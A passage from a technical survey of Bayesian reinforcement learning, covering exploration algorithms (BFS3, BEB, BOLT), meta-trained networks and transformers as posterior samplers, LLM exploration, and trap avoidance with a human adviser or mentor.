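*Learning is planning* (Asmuth and Littman, 2012) bases BFS3's search of the belief tree on sparse sampling, which tries every action C times at every node down to depth d. Sparse sampling can find a near-optimal action however many states there are, but with A actions its tree has (AC)ᵈ nodes. With 2 actions, 5 samples of each and a depth of 15, that is 10¹⁵ nodes.

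BFS3 usually needs only part of this tree. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each node, follows the action with the highest upper bound, and then moves to a next state whose value is still very uncertain. After each simulation, it updates the bounds with the Bellman equation. Unlike BAMCP, it draws a new MDP from the updated posterior for every transition, which can be slow if the posterior is complicated.

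Upper bounds can also be slow to improve, which is how Guez and colleagues explain BFS3's low score in the maze. Even after one simulation has solved the maze, unexplored routes keep high upper bounds until the search has fully expanded the tree to the depth of the solution. BAMCP uses average rewards, so a single success immediately attracts more simulations.

Asmuth and Littman argue that, with high probability, BFS3 acts nearly Bayes-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. They make two assumptions:

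- The search is good enough to plan nearly optimally in the true MDP if the agent knows it.
- After N observations of any state-action pair, the posterior predicts the next state accurately.

The agent ignores further observations of a state-action pair after the first N, so at most N × S × A observations can change its beliefs. If the search misjudges a state's value, it must overestimate it, and there must be something left to learn beyond that state. The agent therefore either acts well or heads towards new information, and it can do the latter only a limited number of times.

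The first assumption, that far fewer than Aᵈ simulations are enough, excludes the worst case of planning. Asmuth and Littman acknowledge that a combination lock can require Aᵈ simulations, and they call the assumption "theoretically dubious but practically reasonable".

Another test of BFS3 used Wumpus World, a 4 × 4 maze where an agent that falls into a pit stays there forever and one that meets a monster gets eaten. The agent can't see these dangers, but it feels a breeze next to a pit and smells the monster when it is near. BFS3's average score rose from 0.267 with 500 simulations per step to 0.358 with 1,000 and 0.499 with 5,000. A carefully tuned bonus method scored 0.508. Searching for longer clearly helps when the environment provides clues, though here the agent also had the correct prior.

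### A bonus that shrinks with experience

Bonus methods don't search the belief tree at all. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proposed the Bayesian exploration bonus, or BEB, for agents with known rewards and Dirichlet counts. The agent solves the expected MDP, but replaces each reward R(s, a) with

R(s, a) + β / (1 + n(s, a))

where n(s, a) is the total count for that state-action pair, including the counts in the prior. The beliefs stay fixed during planning, so ordinary value iteration is enough. After each real step, the agent updates its counts and plans again.

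The bonus compensates for the missing belief updates. When an agent has a total count of n for a state-action pair, one more observation changes its predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, and the extra reward it could gain from learning shrinks at the same rate. For an agent that plans H steps ahead with rewards between 0 and 1, Kolter and Ng show that β = 2H² keeps its value estimates at least as high as the true Bayes-optimal value.

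They conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent is within ε of Bayes-optimal on all but about

(S A H⁶ / ε²) × log(SA / δ)

steps, up to a constant factor. (Values here are total rewards over H steps, and the agent stops updating a pair's counts once they exceed 4H³/ε.) With 5 states, 2 actions, H = 6 and ε = 0.6, the first factor alone is about 1.3 million. In practice, Kolter and Ng found that much smaller bonuses worked better. On a chain with H = 6, the theorem requires β = 72, but they got good results with 2.5.

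Many algorithms with guarantees for every MDP use a bonus proportional to 1/√n, which shrinks more slowly than BEB's 1/(1 + n) and so makes the agent explore more. After 100 observations, 1/√n is 0.1, while 1/(1 + n) is about 0.01. Kolter and Ng prove that a bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, at a rate of 1/nᵖ with p above 1/2, can leave an agent with the worse of two arms forever. In their example, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and the other always gives slightly less than 3/4. After an unlucky run on the first arm, the agent switches to the second and has no reason to switch back. This doesn't contradict their guarantee for BEB, which compares it only with the Bayes-optimal policy, because a Bayes-optimal agent can make the same mistake.

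### Optimism about transitions

BEB adds a bonus to the rewards, even though the agent already knows them and is uncertain only about the transitions. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions (Extended Version)* (Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet, 2012) proposes making the transitions optimistic instead. Its algorithm, BOLT, plans as if the agent had seen each action lead η more times to whichever next state would be best for the agent.

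For example, if two next states each have a count of 1 and η = 7, BOLT raises the probability of the better one from 1/2 to 8/9. If each has a count of 50, the probability rises only to 57/107, or about 0.53. However large η is, the probability never exceeds 1, so BOLT's estimate of the reward can't exceed what the best next state provides. But each planning update takes about S times as long as in BEB.

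Araya-López and colleagues prove that BOLT with η = H is nearly Bayes-optimal on all but about

S A H² / (ε² (1 − γ)²)

steps, ignoring logarithms. Here H is the number of steps the algorithm plans ahead, while the problem itself continues forever. They also report errors in Kolter and Ng's proof, which they describe as fixable after discussing them with the authors. Their own analysis of BEB gives a bound with H⁴ in place of H². With γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.01, H is about 150, so BOLT's bound is 22,500 times smaller.

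In tests on the five-state chain with separate Dirichlet counts, BEB collected an average total reward of 343 over 1,000 steps with β = 1, but only 165 with β = 150. BOLT collected 290 with η = 7 and 279 with η = 150. Planning in the expected MDP without optimism collected 230. BEB did better when well tuned, but BOLT was much less sensitive to its setting, which matters because an agent in an unknown environment can't easily try out different settings first.

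### Why one bad step can be enough

The guarantees for BFS3, BEB and BOLT limit the number of steps on which the agent acts badly, but not how much it loses on those steps. At each step, the theorems compare the agent's value with the Bayes-optimal value from its current state and belief. An agent already in Hell therefore counts as acting optimally, as it does under asymptotic optimality. If it entered Hell on its first step, it has made only one mistake, which even a very strict limit allows.

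Kolter and Ng note that their theorem doesn't specify when the bad steps happen, and that this avoids assumptions about how quickly the agent can move around the environment. The theorem therefore applies to environments with traps, but for the same reason it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid them.

BEB's bonus can lead an agent into a trap. Suppose the path gives a reward of 0.9 per step, as before, and the agent plans 10 steps ahead. Its prior for the bridge has a count of 1 for Heaven and 9 for Hell, and it knows everything else well enough that the other bonuses are negligible. The expected reward is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for staying and only 0.1 × 10 = 1 for crossing. But with β = 2H² = 200, the bonus adds 200/11 = 18.2 to the value of crossing, so the agent crosses immediately. It would cross even with a prior equivalent to 21 earlier crossings that all ended in Hell, because the bonus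 would be 200/22 = 9.1, which is still more than the 9 it expects from staying.

BOLT is more cautious here. With η = 10, it raises the probability of Heaven from 1/10 to 11/20, so crossing appears to be worth 5.5 and the agent stays. But η grows with the planning horizon H, and once H is above 80, the inflated probability exceeds 0.9 and the agent crosses.

A smaller bonus can avoid the trap. With β = 1, BEB assigns crossing a value of only 1.09, so the agent stays on the path. But the theorem no longer applies at that β, and the agent may explore too little in other environments. Both algorithms' bonuses depend only on how little the agent knows, not on whether a mistake would be reversible, and an agent usually knows very little about an action it has sensibly avoided.

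Combining several posterior samples optimistically has a similar effect. BOSS, the predecessor of SBOSS, plans as if the best outcome in any of its samples were available. In the original bridge example, an agent that takes the best of ten draws has a 65% chance of crossing immediately, compared with 10% for a Thompson sampler. Guez and colleagues use a one-step decision of this kind to show that drawing more samples can make BOSS do worse, and that increasing the penalty can make its loss arbitrarily large.

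BAMCP doesn't add optimism to its final decision. With enough simulations, it avoids a trap whenever the Bayes-optimal agent would. With too few, it may miss a danger, or be too cautious because it fails to discover that reading a sign would make a risky action safe.

### Planning until the uncertainty is gone

Once an agent knows which MDP it is in, it no longer needs to plan over beliefs. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, use this fact to measure how hard a Bayes-adaptive MDP is to solve. They assume a finite set of candidate MDPs that includes the true one, and a fixed number of steps H.

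A policy's information horizon is the first step by which the agent is guaranteed to have identified the true MDP. The problem's information horizon, I, is the largest of these values over all policies. If some policy might leave the agent uncertain until the end, I is infinite.

When I is finite, a planner can solve each of the K MDPs separately and use their values at step I. It then works backwards through the belief states for only I steps instead of H. Suppose there are 100 states and 1,000 possible beliefs, which makes 100,000 belief states. With H = 1,000 and I = 10, this method reduces the computation by a factor of about 90.

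Under this strict definition, I is infinite in the bridge example because an agent can stay on the path and learn nothing. It is also infinite if the agent can ignore a sign. In the duplicate-card game, no number of draws makes the agent completely certain. Arumugam and Singh suggest considering a smaller set of policies in such cases.

A short information horizon also doesn't make an environment safe. In the Heaven-and-Hell problem, any first move reveals which environment the agent is in, so the information horizon I is as short as it can be for an agent that doesn't already know. Planning is easy, but that first move may put the agent in Hell.

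Arumugam and Singh also propose rounding the agent's beliefs, much like the grid method described earlier. Every possible belief must be within a distance δ of a grid point, and the grid always includes the beliefs that assign probability 1 to one hypothesis. The distance is total variation, which for two hypotheses is the absolute difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the first hypothesis.

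At the first step, the resulting loss in total reward is at most 4δ(H − 1)H². For H = 10 this bound is 3,600δ, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10 requires δ ≤ 1/3,600. With two hypotheses, that takes about 1,800 grid points.

Coarser rounding saves more computation, but Arumugam and Singh warn that the agent's beliefs may then converge too early and on the wrong answer. With δ = 0.01, a belief that gives a danger a probability of 0.01 can round to certainty that there is no danger. A planner that rounds the danger away always misses it, while a search with 100 random samples misses it about 37% of the time. Rounding can also make an infinite information horizon finite, but in the bridge example it does so only by treating a bridge with a 10% chance of being good as certainly bad. This happens to give the right decision, but if the bridge instead had a 10% chance of being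 bad, the same rounding would treat it as certainly good.

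## Can a neural network be trained to act Bayes-optimally?

Search methods plan afresh before every action. An alternative is to do the planning in advance, by training a neural network in simulated environments. The training repeats three steps many times:

1. Draw an environment at random from the prior.
2. Let the network act in it for a fixed number of steps, without telling it which environment it is in.
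3. Adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely.

The network needs a memory to use what it has already seen. Many researchers use a recurrent network, which at each step combines the latest observation, action and reward with numbers carried over from the previous step. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only this memory changes as the agent learns about a new environment. This method is called memory-based meta-reinforcement learning.

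The training objective is the same as the Bayes-optimal one. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ, about a fraction wᵢ of the simulated environments come from it. A policy's average reward over many simulations therefore approaches w₁V₁ + … + w_K V_K, which is what a Bayes-optimal agent maximises. In the bridge example, a patient agent earns the most on average by reading the sign first, so training rewards this behaviour, but a Thompson sampler never reads the sign.

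The agent still has to fall into Hell many times to learn this, but only in simulation. Most of the computation also happens during training. Afterwards, choosing an action takes one pass through the network.

### Comparisons with exact solutions

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested whether training finds the Bayes-optimal policy. They chose ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each 20 steps long, because they could compute the exact solutions, using the Gittins index for the bandits. They trained ten recurrent networks on each task and compared them with the exact solution over 500 episodes. The networks' predictions and rewards were almost identical to those of the Bayes-optimal agent.

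They also compared what the two kinds of agent store by training another network to translate one agent's memory into the other's. Translating from the trained network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked well, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the trained network stores more than it needs. For example, a Bayesian agent stores the same counts after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but the network may store the two sequences differently. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) added modules that learn to make predictions, and in a two-armed bandit this brought the network's memory closer to the Bayes-optimal beliefs.

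These are easy problems, with two independent arms, few steps and no traps. This kind of comparison requires a known answer, so it provides little evidence about problems where nobody can compute one. Mikulik and colleagues warn that in more complex tasks, the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not converge to it.

### Learning an explicit belief

In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) trained one network to form beliefs and another to act on them. The first network takes the history as input and outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that describes the environment. It learns by predicting the states and rewards of the whole episode, including future ones. The second network receives the current state and this distribution, much as a policy for the Bayes-adaptive MDP receives a belief state.

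One test of VariBAD used a small grid with a hidden goal and ran for six episodes of 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically and, from the second episode on, does as well as an agent that knows where the goal is. Averaged over 20 training runs, VariBAD reached that level in the third episode. Posterior sampling needed all six, because it picks one possible goal at a time, walks straight to it, and often revisits cells it has already ruled out.

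Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to make up to three attempts at each task and to write a reflection between attempts. An action in the first attempt gets credit for 60% of the reward in the second and 36% of the reward in the third. Ordinary training treats attempts separately, so an action gets no credit for finding information that helps in later ones. Compared with ordinary training on the same number of attempts, the method raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated online shop.

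In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) went further and counted only the reward in the final episode. This encourages exploration, but it also means the agent isn't penalized for losses in earlier episodes. The objective suits tasks that start afresh each episode, but it would be a bad one if a mistake in the first episode did lasting harm.

### When training doesn't discover exploration

Training can fall short of the optimum even when the objective is right. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) found that leading methods trained on total reward failed when exploring required giving up immediate reward, even on bandit problems.

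The earlier example with ten rounds and two options suggests how this can happen. Suppose an untrained network chooses B with probability p in every round, whatever it has seen. Its expected total is 10 × (0.5 − 0.1p), so it earns more by choosing B less often. Training may therefore push p towards zero before the network has learned to use what it observes after choosing B. At p = 0, its expected total is 5.0, compared with 6.7 for the Bayes-optimal policy. *First-Explore, then Exploit* avoids the problem by training two policies, one to explore and one to exploit, then combining them.

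### Training on optimal actions

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward objective with a prediction task. The training program draws an environment and records some interactions with it. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads the whole history at once and learns to predict the best action in a given state. A solver with full access to the environment provides the correct answer. Lee and colleagues call the trained network a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT).

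This small change turns the Bayes-optimal agent into a Thompson sampler. Suppose the same history occurs in 1,000 simulated environments, and B is the best action in 400 of them. The transformer makes the best predictions by giving B a probability of 0.4, which is the posterior probability that B is optimal. An agent that chooses its actions at random with these probabilities is doing Thompson sampling.

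In an MDP, a transformer that drew each action independently could mix plans meant for different environments. Lee and colleagues' theorem therefore assumes that the transformer also receives as input the actions it has already chosen in the current episode, so that it can stay consistent with one hypothesis. They prove that its behaviour then has exactly the same distribution as PSRL's. The proof also assumes that the transformer fits its training distribution perfectly, and that whatever collected the interactions had no hidden knowledge of the environment.

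The practical version leaves out the extra input, but it explored well in their experiments. In five-armed bandits over 500 steps, it matched ordinary Thompson sampling. They also tested it in a dark 10 × 10 room, with the goal hidden in positions that weren't used in training. Given a record of random wandering that had scored an average of 1.1, it scored 61.5.

None of these environments had traps, and the method doesn't protect against them. The solver that supplies the correct answers is given whether the bridge is good, so it never reads the sign, and the transformer doesn't learn to read it. Crossing is the correct answer in 10% of the environments, so a transformer that hasn't read the sign crosses with probability 0.1 at each draw.

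Always taking the most probable action would keep the agent on the path here, but it doesn't work in general because it doesn't account for how bad the other outcome is. If the bridge were good with probability 0.6, the agent would cross for an expected value of 0.6, when it could have stayed on the path and got 0.9.

### Is a trained transformer really a posterior sampler?

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested this on three kinds of bandit. In the simplest cases, a Bayesian agent's choice depends only on how often it has tried each arm and the total reward from each, so the order of the history shouldn't matter. They sorted histories by reward, or changed individual rewards while keeping each arm's total about the same, and compared the transformer's choices across 5,000 environments. Its average action probabilities changed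 in every test.

A second test used the fact that a Bayesian agent can't expect its beliefs to drift in a particular direction. If it gives an action a probability of 0.4 now, then its future probabilities for that action, averaged over everything it expects to see, must also be 0.4. Chen and colleagues trained two variants of DPT that also predict rewards, and had them generate their own futures. One variant failed every test and the other failed all but two.

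These failures don't mean that the agents act badly, because a test with 5,000 samples can detect very small deviations. In one type of bandit, one variant's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling. But proofs about exact posterior sampling don't automatically apply to these agents, and Phan and colleagues showed that small errors in a posterior can cause regret to grow forever.

### Posterior sampling with language models

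Another option is to keep the PSRL algorithm and use language models to carry out its steps. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) uses three language models. The first reads a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and proposes a plausible environment. The second acts as if that environment were the real one. The third updates the summary after the episode.

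The summary isn't a real posterior, but the agent explored well in several small tasks. It explored more effectively than other designs built from language models in a version of the word game Wordle and in a combination lock task with 720 possible codes, eight attempts and feedback on every digit. In a five-armed bandit, it had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling over 100 rounds, but only at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random. At lower temperatures, it often just chose the arm that had done best so far.

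The agent was less reliable when actions had random results. In a RiverSwim problem shortened to three states, it did badly with GPT-4o and matched ordinary PSRL with o1-mini, but planning problems returned when the river was longer. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

The prior was important in a customer-service task where the agent had to find the cause of a customer's problem within 20 turns. When GPT-4o wrote the list of possible causes, it sometimes left out the real one. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the real cause, without identifying it, the agent did far better than the alternatives.

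Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, instead adjust a model's weights so that the model proposes each candidate with roughly the posterior probability that the candidate is best. They prove a regret bound and apply the method to searches for quantum circuits and heat-stable proteins, among other things.

### How language models explore by default

Without such a structure, language models often explore too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between a better and a worse partner in each of 50 rounds. Across 30 runs, they typically settled on one partner within the first few rounds and kept it, often the worse one. Adding randomness may not help. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that a higher temperature mostly changed how the behaviour looked and left the underlying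 strategy rigid.

The wording of a task can also act like a strong prior. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the arms meaningful names and found that models explored less. This helped when the names matched the rewards but severely hurt performance when they were misleading.

A model's stated intention to explore is weak evidence that it will try something new. In the design tasks of *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their traces, but the strength of the stated intention did not correlate with how novel or rare their choices were. The correlation became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

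*Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that models trained mainly to complete tasks stopped exploring too early, and that rewarding them for discovering important parts of the environment made them better at the tasks.

### What training can't guarantee

The failures above are experimental results. There are also three general arguments for caution, which apply even to a well-designed training program.

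The first is worst-case hardness, which applies to training as to any other algorithm. In the formula games, a tiny network can store an assignment that makes every clause true, but under the usual assumptions, polynomial-time training cannot always find one.

Rare traps also make training difficult. Suppose a shortcut raises the agent's value by 0.00005 in most environments but lowers it by almost 1 in one environment out of 10,000. Taking the shortcut lowers the average value by about 0.00005, so a Bayes-optimal agent avoids it. But a batch of 1,000 simulated environments has a 90% chance of containing no trap, and the shortcut then looks like a pure gain. The batch needs about 160,000 environments for the expected loss to be twice the sampling error.

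A designer who knows about the trap can simulate it more often and reduce its weight in the average to compensate. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) also simulates risky environments more often, but changes the objective to the average score over the worst-scoring fraction of environments. If that fraction is 1%, the trap makes up 1% of the environments in the average, and taking the shortcut lowers that average by about 0.01, or 200 times as much as before. The resulting agent is more cautious than a Bayes-optimal one, so it may refuse risks that are worth taking.

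Finally, the agent's performance depends on how well the simulated prior matches the environments it meets in use. Lee and colleagues' regret bound for DPT grows in proportion to the mismatch. If an environment is ten times as common in use as in training, the bound is ten times as large, and if it never appeared in training, there is no bound.

More testing in the same simulator doesn't reveal this kind of error. Suppose 95% of the simulated bridges are good, but only 10% of real ones are. Training then produces an agent that crosses, and it scores 0.95 in every simulated test even though its expected value on a real bridge is 0.1.

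## Can an agent with a human adviser avoid traps and still learn?

Someone who knows the real bridge could stop an agent whose simulator was wrong about it. Several researchers have proved that an agent with such an adviser can avoid traps and learn to act well while needing help less and less often.

### Delegating to an adviser

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent has one extra action, letting an adviser choose. The adviser's choice affects the environment exactly as if the agent had made it, and the agent sees both the choice and the next state. The environment never resets, so a trap is permanent.

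The adviser has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that enters a trap.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability above some minimum ε.

The second condition is weak. In a bandit with four arms and no traps, an adviser who picks arms at random satisfies it for any ε below 1/4. An agent that always delegated to this adviser would do no better than random guessing, so it must learn to outperform its adviser.

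Each hypothesis now has two parts, an MDP and the policy that the adviser follows in it. The agent starts with K such hypotheses, equally weighted, and runs a modified version of PSRL:

1. At the start of each episode of τ steps, it draws a hypothesis from the posterior and adopts that hypothesis's optimal policy.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If the adviser might take this action under all of them, the agent takes it. If the adviser would never take it under even one of them, the agent delegates.
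3. It updates the weights on the new state and, if it delegated, on the adviser's choice.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose weight is below a threshold η. If it discards the one it was following, it spends the rest of the episode taking any action that passes the check in step 2, and delegates when there is none.

As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, any action that passes the check is one the real adviser might take, so it can't be a trap.

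In the bridge example, the path pays 0.9 per step and the bridge is good with probability 0.1. Suppose the adviser never crosses a bad bridge and crosses a good one with probability 0.2 each time the agent delegates. When the agent draws "the bridge is good", it delegates instead of crossing, because the adviser would never cross a bad bridge. Each time the adviser stays on the path, the odds that the bridge is good fall by a fifth. With η = 0.01, the agent discards "the bridge is good" after 11 such delegations and stays on the path forever.

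If the bridge is good, the adviser crosses within those 11 delegations with probability 91%. As γ tends to 1 with η fixed, the agent's value tends to 0.909, compared with 0.9 for the unaided Bayes-optimal agent and 0.1 for an ordinary Thompson sampler.

If the agent never discarded hypotheses, one with a weight of one in a billion could keep it asking about the same action for a very long time. But when it discards hypotheses, it may discard the true one. The probability of this is at most η each time, and the agent can discard hypotheses at most K − 1 times, so the overall risk is at most η(K − 1). In the bridge example, this limit is 1%, and the actual risk is 0.1 × 0.8¹¹, or 0.86%.

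### Regret and the number of questions

Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret over the K hypotheses is at most a constant times

ηK + c/τ + √((1 − γ) τ ln K / η) + (1 − γ) τ (1/ε + A) ln K / η²

Here A is the number of actions, and c measures how much total reward the agent can lose from a recoverable mistake. The first term comes from the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, and the second from changing policy between episodes. The third is the loss from following wrong hypotheses. The last comes from delegation, since the adviser's choices are safe but may be poor.

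With suitable values of η and τ, and γ close enough to 1, the regret under every single hypothesis is at most a constant times

(K⁶ ln K × (1/ε + A) × (c + 1) × (1 − γ))^(1/4)

This bound tends to zero as γ tends to 1, even if the environments contain traps, but slowly: to halve it, 1 − γ must be 16 times smaller. The bound also grows slightly faster than K^1.5, so doubling the number of hypotheses makes it about three times as large. Averaging over the hypotheses instead of covering each one separately reduces the bound by a factor of K.

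Even for a short list of hypotheses, the regret bounds can require a very long horizon to be useful. Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and 4 actions, with ε = 0.1 and c = 1. If the unspecified constant is 1, the bound for each hypothesis falls below 1, the largest possible regret, only when the agent's effective horizon exceeds about 64 million steps. For the bound on regret averaged over the hypotheses, a horizon of 6,400 steps is enough. The bridge example shows that the algorithm can do much better than its bound.

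With high probability, the number of delegations grows at most like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so making the horizon 16 times as long only about doubles this bound. The proof resembles Russo and Van Roy's argument about information. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so the adviser's choice is informative. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln K, and each delegation reduces it by at least order ηε in expectation, so the expected number of delegations is at most about ln K/(ηε).

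A less competent adviser raises the bound on delegations more than the bound on regret. With four actions, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the delegation bound by about 25 and the regret bound by about 3.

### Why advice makes the computation easy

The algorithm is weakly feasible because it solves K ordinary MDPs in advance, one per hypothesis, and then makes at most K × A checks and K updates at each step. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10 actions, that is about 11,000 operations per step.

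This is consistent with the earlier hardness results, which concern agents without help. In the formula games, the adviser never makes a choice that leads to Hell, so an agent can delegate all n choices and reach Heaven every time. In the four-clause game with γ = 0.99, delegating achieves a value of 0.980, compared with 0.735 for the unaided Bayes-optimal agent. Advice can help more than unlimited computing power because it provides information that the agent couldn't have obtained safely by itself.

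### When the adviser makes mistakes

The guarantee depends heavily on the adviser never entering a trap. If the adviser in the bridge example has a 1% chance of crossing a bad bridge by mistake at each delegation, 11 delegations carry about a 10% risk of Hell.

The agent can also often repeat a mistake that the adviser rarely makes, because it counts an action as safe if the adviser has any chance of taking it, however small. Suppose a human driver overtakes on a blind bend once in 1,000 opportunities. An agent that knows this counts overtaking there as safe, and may do it at every blind bend if that is the best action under the hypothesis it has drawn. If every hypothesis gives the adviser at least a tiny probability of taking every action, the agent counts all actions as safe, so it never delegates and becomes an ordinary Thompson sampler. A designer could set a higher minimum probability,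 but Kosoy's proof doesn't cover this version.

A related problem is that the adviser has to be safe in every state, including states it would almost never reach alone. If the agent takes 30 actions in a row, each of which the adviser would have taken with probability 0.1, the adviser would have taken the whole sequence with probability 10⁻³⁰. It may have no experience of the states this leads to.

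The adviser could also be an existing policy with a good safety record, such as an old autopilot that engineers want to improve. Kosoy has suggested elsewhere that an AI system could get such a policy by imitating people, much as each person starts with knowledge learned from others.

But a safe baseline isn't enough for the agent to improve. If the old autopilot always stays on the path, even when the bridge is good, the agent never learns that crossing is safe. It eventually discards the hypothesis that the bridge is good and gets 0.9 forever. Adding random actions to the baseline would let the agent discover more, but could also lead it into a trap.

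### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use pessimism to keep the agent safe and the adviser, whom they call a mentor, mainly to stop it from being too timid. Their setting is far more general. It allows infinitely many hypotheses, as long as they can be numbered, and environments that depend on the whole history.

The agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and selects them from the top until their total weight exceeds a threshold β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value:

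max over policies π of { min over selected hypotheses i of Vᵢ(π) }

Raising β makes the agent more cautious, because it then considers the worst case over more hypotheses. In an earlier example, a path gives a reward of 0.995 per step, and a bridge leads to a reward of 1 per step with probability 0.99 and to Hell with probability 0.01. With β = 0.95, the agent selects only the hypothesis that the bridge is good, and crosses. With β = 0.995, it selects both hypotheses. Crossing then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent stays on the path, as a Bayes-optimal agent would.

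A high β can also make the agent refuse risks that are worth taking. If the path gives a reward of only 0.1, a Bayes-optimal agent crosses for an expected value of 0.99, but the agent with β = 0.995 still stays. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

The mentor helps with this. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor, and computes how well the mentor would do if both were true. It asks the mentor to act if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. Suppose the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the mentor would cross immediately. The agent then asks with probability 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.45, or about 22%, and if the mentor crosses, the agent gets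 across too.

Suppose the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and true rewards stay above some positive minimum. Then, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

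These results are weaker than a regret bound, which traps make impossible in environments this general. Like asymptotic optimality, they don't account for earlier losses, and they don't limit how long the agent takes or how many questions it asks.

### Avoiding what has never happened

A separate theorem concerns safety. Take any event that hasn't happened yet, such as an explosion. The probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

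(1 − β) / w

where w is the prior weight of a "twin" of the true environment. The twin is identical until the event happens, and after that it gives a reward of 0 forever.

The proof relies on the twin making the same predictions as the true environment until the event happens. Until then, evidence can't lower the twin's weight relative to the true environment's. If the twin's weight is above 1 − β, it must be among the selected hypotheses, because the others can't add up to more than β. Any plan that causes the event immediately then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any plan with a positive worst-case value, and asks the mentor if there is none. The only remaining risk is that misleading observations lower the true environment's weight, and the twin's with it. The probability that the true environment's weight ever falls to 1/x of its initial value is at most 1/x, which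 gives the bound.

The dogmatic priors described earlier also give weight to twins with a Hell, and this can trap an agent in a foolish policy. Here the same kind of twin keeps the agent safe, and the mentor can show the agent that a new action is harmless.

The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. But the agent's hypotheses must include the twin. In the theorem they do, because they include every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. The event must also be simple enough to detect within similar limits.

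Prior weights in such a large class can be tiny. If the twin's weight is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be below 10⁻⁸. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could control the agent for a while at the start. Evidence from this period would raise the weight of the true environment and its twins, so a lower β would be enough.

The theorem also applies to good events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent is as unlikely to produce the first cure for a disease as to cause the first explosion, unless the mentor takes the decisive step. Nor does the theorem rule out disasters that the mentor causes. As β tends to 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, but this ensures safety only if everything the mentor might do is safe.

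### The cost of pessimistic plans

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only when its class of hypotheses is very simple. They hope that practical approximations will keep its safety properties, and that better methods for Bayesian reasoning will help.

The worst-case value can be too hard to compute even for a finite list of small MDPs. In the formula games without coin flips, suppose β is high enough to select all m clauses. If the formula is satisfiable, one policy reaches Heaven in every environment, so the worst-case value is γⁿ. If it isn't, every deterministic policy, the only kind Cohen and Hutter consider, leads to Hell in at least one environment, so the worst-case value is 0. Deciding whether the worst-case value is zero is therefore NP-hard, and so is approximating that value to within any fixed factor.

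Kosoy's agent avoids this difficulty by making a separate plan for each hypothesis instead of looking for a single plan that works under all of them. When the hypotheses differ on what is safe, the agent lets the adviser decide.

### Advice that transfers between similar states

Both agents need a prior that includes the true environment and have to compute a posterior. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) has neither requirement. It faces a sequence of T situations, and in each one it either acts or asks what the mentor would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the overall probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

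In a realistic environment, the agent may never see exactly the same situation twice, so it has to apply old answers to new situations. The paper assumes "local generalization":

| μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here μ(s, a) is the payoff of action a in situation s, m(s) is the mentor's action in s, and L is a constant. If the agent in s uses the mentor's action from a similar situation s′, it loses at most L times the distance between s and s′.

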